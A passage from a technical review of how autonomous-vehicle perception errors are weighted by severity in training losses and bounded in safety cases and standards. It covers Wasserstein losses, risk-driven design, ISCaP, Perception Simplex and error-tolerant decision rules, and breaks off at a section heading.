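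Engineers can change a threshold without retraining the network when the planner changes, and the vehicle can vary it with its own speed. But a threshold of 1% is correct only if the probabilities are calibrated, which means that about 1% of the crops with an output of 1% show a pedestrian. Suppose a network outputs 0.1% for each of 1,000 crops, 20 of which show pedestrians. The rule discards them all, for a loss of 20 × 100 = 2,000 units. Reporting them all would have given a loss of 980 units.

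Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but still rank examples well, and suggests finding the best threshold by experiment. Engineers can do the same with a neural network by testing several thresholds on held-out data. They need a lot of data, because even 10,000 image crops that each have a 1% chance of showing a pedestrian contain only about 100 pedestrians, give or take 20.

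### Pricing each confusion

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability assigned to the true class. For a pixel that shows a car, one segmentation network might give probability 0.4 to car, 0.5 to bus and 0.1 to road, while another gives 0.4 to car, 0.1 to bus and 0.5 to road. The cross-entropy is 0.92 for both, but a planner will avoid a bus and may drive over an area classified as road.

To separate these cases, two related papers replace cross-entropy with a loss based on the Wasserstein distance: *Importance-Aware Semantic Segmentation in Self-Driving with Discrete Wasserstein Training* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) and *Reinforced Wasserstein Training for Severity-Aware Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total distance that probability must move between classes for the predicted distribution to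 match the true one. Moving one unit from class i to class j adds d(i, j) to the total.

Finding the cheapest way to do this can be slow. But if the pixel has a single true class t, there is only one way, which is to move everything to t. The loss is then a simple sum:

L = Σ_i s_i × d(i, t)

Here s_i is the predicted probability of class i, and d(i, t) is the severity of labelling t as i, with zero for the correct label. If labelling a car as a bus has severity 1 and labelling it as road has severity 10, the first network above has a loss of 1.5 and the second a loss of 5.1. The severity can also differ by direction, since labelling a person as road is worse than labelling road as a person.

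This sum is the expected cost if the network picked its label at random according to its own probabilities. For an ambiguous pixel, the sum is smallest when the network puts all the probability on the label with the lowest expected cost. Training on this sum alone therefore doesn't produce calibrated probabilities, and engineers who change their cost matrix have to retrain the network.

Liu and colleagues tested the loss on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street images with 2,975 for training. They compared it with cross-entropy and with an earlier "importance-aware" loss, which gives people and vehicles more weight than buildings or sky. The table shows the IoU, in percent, for a network called SegNet:

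| Class | Cross-entropy | Importance-aware loss | Wasserstein loss, squared costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person** | 62.8 | 84.1 | 87.5 |
| **Car** | 89.3 | 91.1 | 93.4 |
| **Motorcycle** | 35.8 | 22.2 | 42.0 |
| **Mean of all classes** | 57.0 | 65.7 | 68.0 |

On CamVid, a smaller dataset, another network's IoU for pedestrians was 64.6 with cross-entropy, 69.5 with the importance-aware loss and 73.4 with the Wasserstein loss.

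For these tests, Liu and colleagues used a matrix that gives every wrong label for a given true class the same penalty. The scores are therefore evidence for weighting errors by true class, but not for penalizing some wrong labels more than others within a class. IoU couldn't measure the benefit of doing that, because it counts every wrong pixel equally. They do report that SegNet's predictions for cars were more concentrated on car, truck and bus with the Wasserstein loss, while the other losses led to more confusions with people, bicycles or sky.

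They also tested the loss in the CARLA simulator. The average distance between collisions with a person rose from 12.6 to 30.4 km in the training conditions and from 2.5 to 7.8 km in a new town. With an independent driving system, the distance per collision of any kind rose from 12.4 to 20.7 km. But that system covered only 31.9 km with the old loss and 47.5 km with the new one, which implies just two or three collisions in each test, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

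Liu and colleagues had to assign penalties to crashes to train the driving agent in the simulator. The agent earns 1 point per step for smooth driving and loses 2.5 points for a crash at severity S0, 5 at S1, 7.5 at S2 and 10 at S3. The penalty for a potentially fatal crash (S3) is therefore only four times the penalty for the mildest one (S0), although any crash also ends the run, so the agent can't earn any more points.

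They then gradually replaced the hand-set cost matrix with one computed from the segmentation network. Each entry is the distance between the average internal features of two classes, so it measures how differently the network represents them. Crash severity can influence these entries only indirectly.

Both kinds of matrix assign the same penalty to a misclassified pedestrian pixel whether the pedestrian is 10 or 40 metres away, and whether the vehicle is travelling at 30 or 100 km/h. A pedestrian at 10 metres covers about 16 times as many pixels as one at 40 metres, and so has more influence on the total loss. This difference comes from the geometry of the camera and does not depend on the vehicle's speed.

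### A risk function for each error in each state

In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) judge the severity of an error by its effect on the whole system. To do this, they keep the controller fixed, use a model of how the system moves from one state to the next, and assume a distribution of future perception errors based on an existing network or expert knowledge.

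They then use dynamic programming to work backwards from the end of the episode. The cost of each final state is known, so they can calculate the cost of each state one step earlier, then two steps earlier, and so on. The result is a risk function ρ(s, ε), which gives the expected future cost if perception makes error ε in state s and later errors follow the assumed distribution. The difference ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0) corresponds to h, the extra harm from an error, in the earlier formula for expected harm.

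Because the assumed error distribution may be wrong, they can also average over only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. They add the risk to the ordinary loss:

L_R = L + λ × ρ(s, ŝ − s)

Here ŝ is the state the network estimates, and λ is the weight on the risk. If every error in a state leads to the same risk, the added term is constant and has no effect on training, however dangerous the state is.

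The first test used a simulated pendulum that a motor has to keep within 45 degrees of upright. The network estimates the pendulum's angle and speed from two camera images. Suppose the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to one side. If the network estimates 0.4, the motor still pushes in the right direction. If it estimates 0, the motor does nothing and the pendulum may fall. A squared-error loss treats these two errors as equal, while the risk function penalizes the second more.

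With 10,000 training images, the risk term raised the mean time to failure from 234 to 492 steps, out of a maximum of 500. This was the best result from five settings for how pessimistic the risk function is. The other four gave between 391 and 489 steps.

Corso and colleagues also used the risk function to choose training data. They sampled more images from states where the worst possible error adds the most risk compared with no error. With only 50 training images, this raised the time to failure from 152 steps to the maximum of 500 in all five trials, again at the best setting. The other settings gave 273 to 438 steps.

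The second test was a camera system that detects other aircraft so that an automatic controller can climb or descend to avoid them. The risk of a miss was highest when there was just enough time left to escape. It was low when a collision was so close that detection could no longer prevent it. Corso and colleagues trained a standard detector on 10,000 images from a flight simulator and ran it through 1,000 encounters, all of which would end in a near-collision if neither aircraft took action. They trained each version three times:

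| Training method | Near-collisions compared with baseline | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary loss and data** | – | 78% | 38% |
| **Risk term in the loss** | Slightly fewer | 82% | 37% |
| **Risk-driven data** | 33% fewer | 77% | 39% |
| **Both** | 37% fewer | 79% | 39% |

With the risk-driven detector, near-collisions fell by more than a third, while recall rose by one percentage point and precision barely changed. Precision and recall were measured on images with the other aircraft placed at random, so they give little weight to the situations where detection matters. The detector made about as many errors overall, but fewer at dangerous moments.

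The risk term alone probably had little effect because a loss can only use the images in the training set, and few randomly placed aircraft are at the critical distance.

### From aircraft to cars

Corso and colleagues gave false positives no risk in the aircraft test, because a needless climb wastes time but doesn't lead to a collision in the encounters they used. In a car, a phantom object can trigger hard braking in front of a car that is following closely. A risk function for cars therefore has to include phantoms as a type of error and the gap to the car behind as part of the state. Otherwise, the risk term would always push the classifier towards reporting an object, and only the ordinary loss would penalise false positives.

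The calculation would also be much larger for a street scene. The aircraft model has about 108,000 combinations of relative height, vertical speed, time and previous action, and a single Intel Core i7 processor solved it in under 10 seconds. Describing ten road users by position and velocity in two dimensions takes 40 values. Dividing each value into ten steps gives 10⁴⁰ combinations. Engineers would have to approximate the risk function, a problem that Corso and colleagues leave to future work.

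The method also assumes that perception uses only the current state, which rules out systems that filter their estimates over time, as the trackers in most cars do. The risk function is specific to one controller, so a planner update can make the old weights wrong.

### Training detectors to place boxes safely

Liao and colleagues avoid modelling the vehicle's motion and instead use geometry. They use the weighted IoU from their test of roadside sensors, which they call ego-centric IoU (EC-IoU). Each point on the object has the weight

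(distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α

where a larger α makes the near side more important. Suppose a car 4 metres long is directly ahead, with its centre 10 metres away, and the predicted box has the right size but is 1 metre out of place. Ignoring the car's width, the scores are:

| Predicted box | IoU | EC-IoU, α = 2 | EC-IoU, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 metre too close** | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
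| **1 metre too far away** | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

As a training loss, EC-IoU therefore penalises the second error more. Liao and colleagues trained two camera-based detectors, PGD and PETR, on nuScenes for 12 passes through the data, then for 6 more with either the ordinary loss or EC-IoU. They averaged three runs of each. With EC-IoU and α = 4, PGD's mAP rose from 46.9% to 47.6%, and its score on their safety metric, NDS-USC, rose from 64.2% to 65.4%. PETR's safety score rose from 64.1% to 64.8%. The gains were small, but ordinary accuracy did not fall.

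Like USC, the loss treats a box that is too close as safer whatever is behind the vehicle. It also doesn't depend on speed.

### End-to-end training

An end-to-end system is a network that engineers train as a whole, from camera images to the planned path. In principle, this could remove the need to weight perception errors by severity, because the planning loss already penalises them only when they lead to a bad path.

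Most such systems learn to plan by imitating recorded human drivers, so their loss can measure distance from the human path instead of counting wrong labels. That distance also doesn't reflect the risk of injury. If a human driver passed a pedestrian with a metre to spare, a path half a metre closer to the pedestrian gets the same penalty as one half a metre farther away.

Liao and colleagues tested a severity-weighted loss in this setting with SparseDrive, a network that detects objects, predicts their motion and plans a path. Its loss is the sum of separate terms for detection, the map, the motion of other road users, planning and depth. They added EC-IoU to the detection term, left the rest unchanged, and averaged ten training runs:

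| Measure | Ordinary loss | With EC-IoU, α = 2 | With EC-IoU, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collision rate** | 0.111% | 0.086% | 0.078% |
| **Distance from human path** | 0.59 m | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |
| **NDS (detection)** | 52.4% | 51.7% | 51.5% |

Collisions fell by 30% at the stronger setting, while imitation and standard detection scores became slightly worse. An engineer choosing by either score would have picked the version that collided most.

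The collision rate fell by only about 3 in 10,000, and the published averages over ten runs don't include the spread. nuScenes consists of recordings, and the earlier *iPad* results showed that a lower collision rate on recordings can go with worse closed-loop driving.

End-to-end training would remove the mismatch only if the loss for the final path measured expected harm. Engineers could try to achieve this by letting the system drive in a simulator and penalising crashes by severity. The result would depend on how realistic the simulator was, and the engineers would still have to choose the size of the penalties, as Liu and colleagues did in CARLA.

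### Weights that fade during training

One objection to severity weights is that they may stop working in large networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 images, with weights of up to 256 to 1 in favour of either class. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they no longer had a clear effect on the share of test images that the networks labelled as dogs.

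The reason is that a large network can fit every training example, so it doesn't have to accept an error on one to avoid an error on another. A simple case shows what happens next. Suppose a classifier has to place a boundary between one pedestrian example and one empty example that are 2 units apart. Let m be the distance from the pedestrian to the boundary, and let k be the overall size of the classifier's weights. For examples that are already on the correct side by a wide margin, cross-entropy behaves like an exponential function. If an error on the pedestrian counts 100 times as much, the loss is roughly

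100 × e^(−k × m) + e^(−k × (2 − m))

The loss is lowest at m = 1 + ln(100) / (2k). With k = 5, the boundary is 1.46 units from the pedestrian, giving her a larger margin than the empty example. With k = 50, the distance is 1.05. Training keeps increasing k because that always lowers the loss once both examples are on the correct side. The boundary therefore approaches the midpoint, where it would have been without the severity weight. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a general mathematical account of this effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

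Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the problem to the exponential. They propose a loss that falls more slowly for correct examples, such as one divided by the margin. In the same two-point case, the loss becomes

100 / (k × m) + 1 / (k × (2 − m))

Now k affects both terms equally, and the best distance is 1.82 units however long training continues. In tests on image datasets, classifiers trained with the weighted loss had up to 9% higher accuracy than those trained with weighted cross-entropy.

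The new loss makes the weights harder to interpret. For one theoretical case with unequal class sizes, Wang and colleagues prove that the loss works well when the weight is close to the cube of the ratio between the class sizes. If one class is ten times as common as the other, the weight should be about 1,000. An engineer using such a loss can't assume that an error that does 100 times the harm needs a weight of 100.

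Another way to preserve the effect of weights is to stop training early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, it separated the common digits from each other by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it had made similar progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighted and unweighted training reach the same end point, and the weights only change the order in which the network learns. Stopping early can reduce accuracy, though, because networks often keep improving on new data after they fit all their training examples.

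Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, restores part of the effect. This fits the two-point case, where the boundary moves back to the midpoint only if k can grow. But the strength of the effect then depends on the size of the penalty, which engineers usually choose for other reasons.

The objection applies most strongly to networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. The detectors that Liao and colleagues trained for 18 passes are probably closer to the early phase, where weighting the loss works. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies another case, in which engineers retrain only a network's last layer, which has too few parameters to fit every example. Collecting more data from dangerous situations also avoids the problem, because new images add information that a larger weight on old images does not.

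### More false alarms

A threshold of 1% produces many false alarms, since 99 out of every 100 reports right at the threshold are wrong. These false alarms are acceptable under the formula because it already includes the penalty for each one, C_FP. If the vehicle brakes too often to be usable, the engineer has set C_FP too low.

Corso and colleagues checked whether their detectors had become safer simply by reporting more aircraft. Precision stayed about the same, so this didn't explain the improvement. A network that learns to detect aircraft better in dangerous situations can reduce misses there without adding false alarms, which lowering the detection threshold can't do.

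Many false alarms also come from forcing the system to choose between a report and silence. A planner that receives the probability itself can respond in degrees. In this example, the costs are again invented:

| Action | Cost if a pedestrian is there | Cost if nobody is there |
|---|---|---|
| **Continue** | 100 | 0 |
| **Slow down** | 20 | 0.1 |
| **Brake hard** | 0 | 1 |

If the vehicle can only continue or brake hard, it brakes hard when the probability is above 1%. If it can also slow down, it does so between about 0.12% and 4.3% and brakes hard only above that range. Adding this option makes the vehicle react to smaller probabilities but make fewer emergency stops.

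### Rare and expensive examples

Large weights also make training less stable. Suppose 1 training image in 1,000 shows a highly dangerous situation and has a weight of 1,000, and the others have a weight of 1. With batches of 64 images, only about 6% of batches contain a dangerous image. In a batch with one dangerous image, it has 94% of the total weight. The direction of training then depends on a few images, and one wrong label among them can do considerable damage.

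The loss of information can be measured by the effective number of examples, for which the standard formula is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With these weights, 100,000 images are equivalent to about 400 equally weighted ones. Using the square root of the weight, about 32, raises the figure to about 53,000. Zhao and Thrampoulidis report that many researchers use such a reduced weight for rare classes. For severity, the reduced weight improves stability, but the loss no longer measures expected harm.

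Engineers can avoid most of the trade-off by adding more dangerous examples instead of giving the existing ones larger weights. With 100 times as many different images of dangerous situations, they can reduce the weight on each from 1,000 to 10. Simulators can supply these images, provided that a detector trained on them also works on real ones.

### Setting the prices

Someone has to decide how much worse one error is than another. Engineers who use the 0-1 loss also make this decision, because they give a missed pedestrian the same weight as a mislabelled parked car. A cost matrix at least states the weights explicitly, so other people can see and dispute them.

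The weights also affect how risk is distributed between people. False alarms mostly affect passengers and following drivers, while misses mostly affect pedestrians. If a manufacturer raises C_FP to make the ride smoother, the car requires a higher probability that someone is in the road before it reacts. The manufacturer's customers notice the smoother ride, but pedestrians have no say in the decision.

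Engineers can test how much a disputed severity weight matters before they agree on its value. If a missed object is weighted 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, the reporting threshold is 2%, and at 1,000 times it is 0.1%. The choice between these weights changes decisions only for objects whose calibrated probabilities fall between the two thresholds. If recorded drives contain many such objects, the manufacturer needs to be able to justify its choice to people outside the company.

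## How safety cases and standards connect the network to the vehicle

A manufacturer that has chosen its severity weights still has to convince people outside the company that the vehicle is safe enough for the road. It usually does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top claim is about the whole vehicle, and engineers break it down into narrower claims until a test or analysis can support each one directly.

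### Crash rates at the top, accuracy at the bottom

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of such arguments, written for Dstl, the British defence research laboratory. One sample claim is that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. The figure is not a target but an illustration of what a developer might support with the evidence then available. A footnote gives the rate for conventional US vehicles as about 2 crashes per million miles. A sample claim about a single component is that "YOLOv3 correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images containing traffic lights".

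Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues point out in *The missing link* (2021) that no argument connects the two claims. If a new version of the detector raised the 87% to 90%, nobody could use the template to calculate whether the crash rate would fall, or by how much. They similarly criticise the safety case framework of Aurora, a self-driving vehicle company, because even its most detailed claims are general, such as the claim that the engineering process is appropriate for a safety-critical design.

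The Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) is a template that links its top claim to its lowest claims by calculation. Every claim in between is an upper bound on a probability, and each step from one level to the next is a calculation. Judgement about evidence is needed only at the lowest claims.

### From a crash probability to a frame test

ISCaP starts with the probability that a randomly chosen frame of driving is a crash caused by perception errors. Its top claim is that this probability stays below some bound γ, assuming the rest of the vehicle works as designed.

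Engineers then divide these crashes into hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a scenario, in which the wrong behaviour would cause a crash, with a sequence of perception errors that would cause that behaviour. For example, the vehicle is waiting to turn left across traffic, and perception misses an oncoming car for long enough that the planner starts the turn. Engineers define the patterns so that they do not overlap, which means that their bounds can simply be added:

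γ = γ_res + γ₁ + γ₂ + …

The term γ_res covers crashes that fit none of the listed patterns. The sum works like a budget, so a manufacturer can allow more risk for one pattern if it allows less for another.

The bound for each pattern is a product of three factors:

γᵢ = scenario rate × pattern rate × crash rate

The scenario rate is how often the scenario occurs. The pattern rate is the probability that the sequence of errors occurs during the scenario, and the crash rate is the probability that a crash follows. Engineers also have to show that perception errors cannot cause a crash in this scenario without that sequence. Otherwise, the product of the three rates would leave out some of the crashes.

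The pattern rate depends on the network more than the other two factors do. It varies with rain, lighting and the objects' appearance, so engineers estimate it separately for each condition and weight the results by how often that condition occurs.

The remaining step is to go from single frames to sequences, and the formula for this depends on the condition causing the errors. Salay and colleagues suggest that position errors caused by rain may be independent from frame to frame, while errors caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car will recur in every frame.

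At the lowest level, testers can measure the share of frames from one scenario and one condition that contain the relevant error. Unlike recall, this metric excludes errors on objects that play no part in the scenario. (The printed formula counts the frames without the error, contrary to its description.) When engineers retrain the network, they only have to remeasure these shares on the same test frames and recalculate the higher-level bounds.

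### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues analyzed one pattern, in which the vehicle approaches a stopped car and the detector misses it. They tested PointPillars, the lidar detector that Oboril and colleagues also used, on frames from KITTI. The vehicle drives at up to 40 km/h and brakes at 2.01 m/s² in normal use and at no more than 2.86 m/s² in an emergency.

From 40 km/h, the vehicle needs 31 metres to stop comfortably and leaves a 4-metre gap, so it starts braking 35 metres from the stopped car. If the car disappears from the planner's object list, the vehicle stops braking and may speed up. The worst place for this to happen is 19.65 metres from the car, where the vehicle has slowed to about 29 km/h. If it accelerates for 0.48 seconds from there, it reaches 34 km/h with about 15.5 metres left, almost exactly the distance it needs for emergency braking.

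At 10 frames a second, 0.48 seconds is 5 frames. The tracker keeps an undetected car for 9 frames before it loses the track, so the detector has to miss the car in at least 14 frames to cause a crash. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. If misses are independent and each has probability p, the pattern rate is at most

P(14 or more misses) = Σ C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55.

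Salay and colleagues expected more misses in crowded scenes, which they defined as scenes with more than 10 objects within 40 metres, so they treated these as a separate condition:

| | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| **Frames tested** | 1,479 | 67 |
| **Share in which the car ahead was missed** | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| **Upper bound on that share (99% confidence)** | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| **Resulting chance of 14 misses in 55 frames** | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |
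| **Upper bound on the share of such scenes** | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two chances by the last row gives a pattern rate of about 1 in 10,000 approaches. For the scenario rate, Salay and colleagues assumed a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. The vehicle covers 1.11 metres per frame, so one frame in 450 ends such an approach. They cautiously set the crash rate to 1. Multiplying the three rates gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame.

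At a constant 40 km/h, this bound is one crash every 126 hours, or about 320 per million miles, from a single pattern. The real rate could be far lower. But the bound is about 160 times the figure that Bloomfield and colleagues give for conventional vehicles, so a manufacturer could not use the bound to argue that the vehicle is as safe as a human driver.

The calculation shows where more evidence would help. Crowded scenes account for 89% of the pattern rate, even though the detector missed cars slightly less often in them, because three misses in only 67 frames leave a wide margin of error. If there were as many crowded frames as uncrowded ones and the share of misses stayed the same, the final bound would be almost nine times lower without any change to the detector.

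Assuming that misses are independent has the opposite effect: it can make the calculated pattern rate too low. In the simple model of persistent errors described earlier, suppose that 90% of misses are followed by another miss and that the overall miss rate is 5.2%. A run of 14 missed frames would then occur in about 7% of approaches, nearly 700 times the calculated pattern rate. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that misses are not independent for unusual cars, which a detector may miss in every frame, and suggest a separate formula for them.

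The figure of 14 is also based on the tracker returning the car to its list at the first new detection. A tracker that requires four consecutive detections, like the one in Schreier and colleagues' simulated vehicle, would leave the car off the list for three more frames, so 11 misses would be enough.

This case study treats all crashes alike. Salay and colleagues propose covering several severity levels with parallel versions of the same argument, each with its own scenarios, patterns and bounds. In the left-turn example, a faster oncoming car makes the crash more severe, and fewer missed frames may be enough to cause it. An engineer could multiply each level's bound by an injury cost and add the results to get a bound on expected harm, but the template leaves the levels separate.

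### Patterns that nobody has listed

The whole argument depends on γ_res, the bound on crashes outside the listed patterns, but the case study does not assign it a number. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from NHTSA's list of pre-crash scenarios, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and using the remaining 0.6% as a basis for γ_res.

The 0.6% is a weak basis for this bound because it is a share of human crashes. An engineer has to multiply it by a crash rate before adding it to the other bounds. At 2 crashes per million miles, the result is 0.012 crashes per million miles. This low figure is correct only if automated vehicles have unlisted crashes as rarely as people do. Salay and colleagues state this dependence on human crash data as an assumption.

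Engineers may list the right scenario but overlook the sequence of errors that makes it dangerous. A pedestrian crossing the road at night is an obvious scenario, but an error pattern defined by missed frames would not have covered the Tempe crash, in which the software kept discarding the pedestrian's motion history. It would not have covered the position error in San Francisco either.

Simulation can find some of these gaps. Salay and colleagues recommend simulating random drives within a scenario and checking that every crash contains the listed pattern, but this finds only errors that the simulator can produce. To keep such doubts visible, Bloomfield and colleagues write reasons why a claim might be false, such as "certain hazards have not been treated", into the safety case itself. They call these reasons defeaters, and each one stays in the safety case until evidence rules it out.

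Road testing can bound the unknown patterns directly, but would take the hundreds of thousands of hours calculated earlier. ISCaP therefore reduces the testing needed for known patterns only.

### What the standards require

The integrity levels (ASILs) in the current (2018) edition of ISO 26262 are poorly suited to learned components. Rigorous development makes a component meet its specification, but nobody can write a full specification for recognising a pedestrian, which is the main reason engineers use machine learning for the task. A network that misses a pedestrian in low sun may also be working exactly as built. Developing the software that runs a network to ASIL D could remove nearly every programming fault, but the network could still miss one pedestrian in ten.

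Pavlitska and colleagues applied the ISO 26262 hazard analysis to a perception network and derived safety goals such as reliable detection in previously unseen driving scenarios. That goal does not include a maximum error rate for detection to count as reliable.

ISO 21448, which does not require a malfunction, fits the problem better. It asks the manufacturer to set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, list four principles for choosing one:

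| Principle | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **GAMAB** (from the French for "globally at least as good") | The new system is at least as safe overall as the one it replaces |
| **Positive risk balance** | The safety benefits outweigh any new risks |
| **ALARP** | The risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| **MEM** (minimal endogenous mortality) | The system adds very little to people's natural risk of death |

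These principles can lead to different decisions. A vehicle slightly safer than the average driver satisfies the first, but it fails the third if a cheap extra sensor would prevent many of its remaining crashes. The manufacturer then turns its chosen criterion into validation targets for types of scenario, such as a number of test hours without a dangerous event.

According to Pavlitska and colleagues, neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024 to fill this gap (Pavlitska and colleagues date it to 2022). It addresses weaknesses such as poor performance on unfamiliar inputs, and recommends redundancy, robustness tests and more varied training data. Abbaspour and colleagues describe it as a complement to the two older standards.

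UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition dates from 2023, is based on the safety case. It lists problems specific to neural networks, including deliberately manipulated inputs, and requires rigorous justification for each safety claim.

Pavlitska and colleagues compare all four standards and mention no minimum recall or maximum misclassification rate in any of them. A universal threshold would make little sense, because the same recall can be adequate in a slow shuttle and dangerous in a car on a motorway. Without one, each manufacturer has to derive its own limit from its acceptance criterion, using an argument like ISCaP or one of the collision-rate models described earlier. An outside assessor has to check that derivation as well as the test results.

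### Hazards from parts without an integrity level

Engineers often exclude parts rated QM (no ASIL) from further safety analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argued in February 2026 that this is a mistake for learned components.

Under ISO 26262, a hazard that can cause only light or moderate injury (S1) and that people can easily control (C1) is always rated QM, however often the situation arises. Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer has to evaluate any hazard above S0 and C0. A part can therefore be rated QM under ISO 26262 and still need analysis under ISO 21448.

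One example is a driver-assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on divided highways with clear lane markings. A perception component decides whether the road qualifies. If it wrongly classifies a road as qualifying, drivers may let go of the wheel where they need to steer. The ISO 26262 analysis rated this hazard QM because the driver remains responsible for the vehicle. The ISO 21448 analysis rated it S2 and C2, meaning it could cause severe injury.

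In the ISO 26262 table, a hazard rated S2 and C2 gets QM only if its exposure rating is E2 or lower. The QM rating in this example therefore means that the situation is rare, though it could still cause harm. This supports the argument that engineers should not read QM as "no danger".

The example is weaker evidence about how much risk such parts add, because Abbaspour and colleagues assume, without calculating the remaining risk, that it exceeds the acceptance criterion. On that assumption, they require several different ways of sensing whether the vehicle is on a permitted road.

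### A simple detector that checks the network

Standards and safety cases help engineers determine how good perception has to be. Engineers can also design the vehicle to depend less on the network. Bloomfield and colleagues, for example, surround a learned component with guards that monitor its environment, health and behaviour.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) adds a second detector whose limits engineers can calculate. The neural network and the usual driving software still drive the vehicle, while an algorithm called Depth Clustering looks for obstacles in the lidar points by geometry alone. If it finds an obstacle that the network has missed and that the vehicle might hit, a safety layer takes corrective action.

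The second detector can be simple because avoiding a collision requires less information than driving. Bansal and colleagues show that a planner can steer around obstacles if it knows the total area they occupy, without knowing what they are or where one ends and the next begins. The detector needs to supply only the distance to the obstacles, with a known maximum error, and a line on the road that the vehicle must not cross.

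Depth Clustering compares points from lidar beams stacked one above another. On flat ground, the line between neighbouring points is level. On an obstacle it rises steeply, and a change of more than 10 degrees marks the point as part of an obstacle. At distance D, a beam that points downwards at angle ξ from a sensor at height H is at height

H − D × tan ξ

Bansal and colleagues prove that the algorithm detects any upright obstacle on flat ground that two beams hit, or that one beam hits if the angle is steep enough. One public dataset uses a lidar with 64 beams spread over 20 degrees. If the beams were evenly spaced, they would be 17 centimetres apart at 30 metres and 42 centimetres apart at 75 metres. Two beams would therefore always hit an obstacle at least 33 centimetres tall at 30 metres, or 83 centimetres tall at 75 metres. Engineers can use such limits and the vehicle's braking rate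 to calculate the maximum speed at which it can stop for every obstacle above a given height.

This guarantee requires certain physical conditions, but unlike the calculation for redundant sensors, it does not require the two detectors to fail independently. Every beam that meets a solid object within range has to return a signal, which very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces can prevent. Haze cuts the lidar's range to about a tenth and dense fog to about a hundredth, so a range of 75 metres falls to 7.5 metres or 75 centimetres. The algorithm also needs at least one point on the ground in front of the obstacle. The lowest beam of this roof lidar reaches the ground 6.7 metres away, so the guarantee does not hold for that sensor in dense fog. The vehicle has to recognise such conditions and slow down or stop, a problem that Bansal and colleagues leave to other research.

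The guarantee also covers only missed obstacles. Bansal and colleagues list the Tempe crash among their reasons for the design, saying that changing labels led the perception system to ignore the pedestrian. But the system was still tracking her at impact, so a monitor that checks only whether the network has reported an object might have found no fault.

The design's other drawback is false alarms. Dust or smoke can reflect a beam early and look like an obstacle, and a detector that ignores classes cannot distinguish a drifting plastic bag from a rock. Like Liao and colleagues' safety metric, the design treats as harmless any error that makes an obstacle appear closer than it is, whatever is behind the vehicle.

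### Decision rules that tolerate errors

In *Safer Than Perception* (ISoLA 2024), Fränzle and Hein leave perception as it is and change the rule that uses its output. In their design, perception divides the area around the vehicle into a grid and labels each cell. Before a critical manoeuvre, such as swerving into the oncoming lane, the vehicle checks a condition on many cells at once. Conditions that are equivalent when perception is perfect can differ greatly in how well they tolerate errors.

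In their example, the vehicle checks 15 cells for a flat obstacle on the road. Any obstacle large enough to matter covers exactly six cells. With perfect perception, it makes no difference whether the rule requires one occupied cell or six. Real perception in the example detects an occupied cell 85% of the time and wrongly reports an empty one as occupied 20% of the time:

| Occupied cells required | False alarm with no obstacle | Detection of one obstacle |
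|---|---|---|
| **1** | 96.5% | Almost 100% |
| **3** | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| **5** | 16.4% | 95.4% |
| **6** | 6.1% | 83.4% |

Requiring six cells cuts false alarms by a factor of 16, to less than a third of the error rate for a single empty cell, but the vehicle then misses one real obstacle in six. The best row depends on what the rule triggers. False alarms are more dangerous than misses if the vehicle responds by swerving into oncoming traffic, but less dangerous if it responds by braking.

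Fränzle and Hein also describe an automatic search for the best rule. It selects the rule with the highest detection rate among those that give the right answer under perfect perception and keep the false alarm rate below a chosen limit. The basic version becomes impractical beyond about 20 cells, but grouping equivalent cases makes larger grids possible. The paper contains no experimental results.

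The guarantee on false alarms holds if the error rates are right and errors in different cells are independent. Fränzle and Hein expect errors in neighbouring cells to be dependent in practice and leave this to future work. In the extreme case, where a reflection makes either all 15 cells look occupied or none, the false alarm rate is 20% whichever rule the vehicle uses. They also expect the benefit to grow exponentially on a finer grid, which is doubtful because smaller neighbouring cells are more likely to share an error.

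The rules are equivalent only if every relevant obstacle covers six cells. If a dangerous object covered just three, the one-cell rule would detect it almost every time, but the six-cell rule would detect it only 34% of the time.

### Contracts and the worst plausible state

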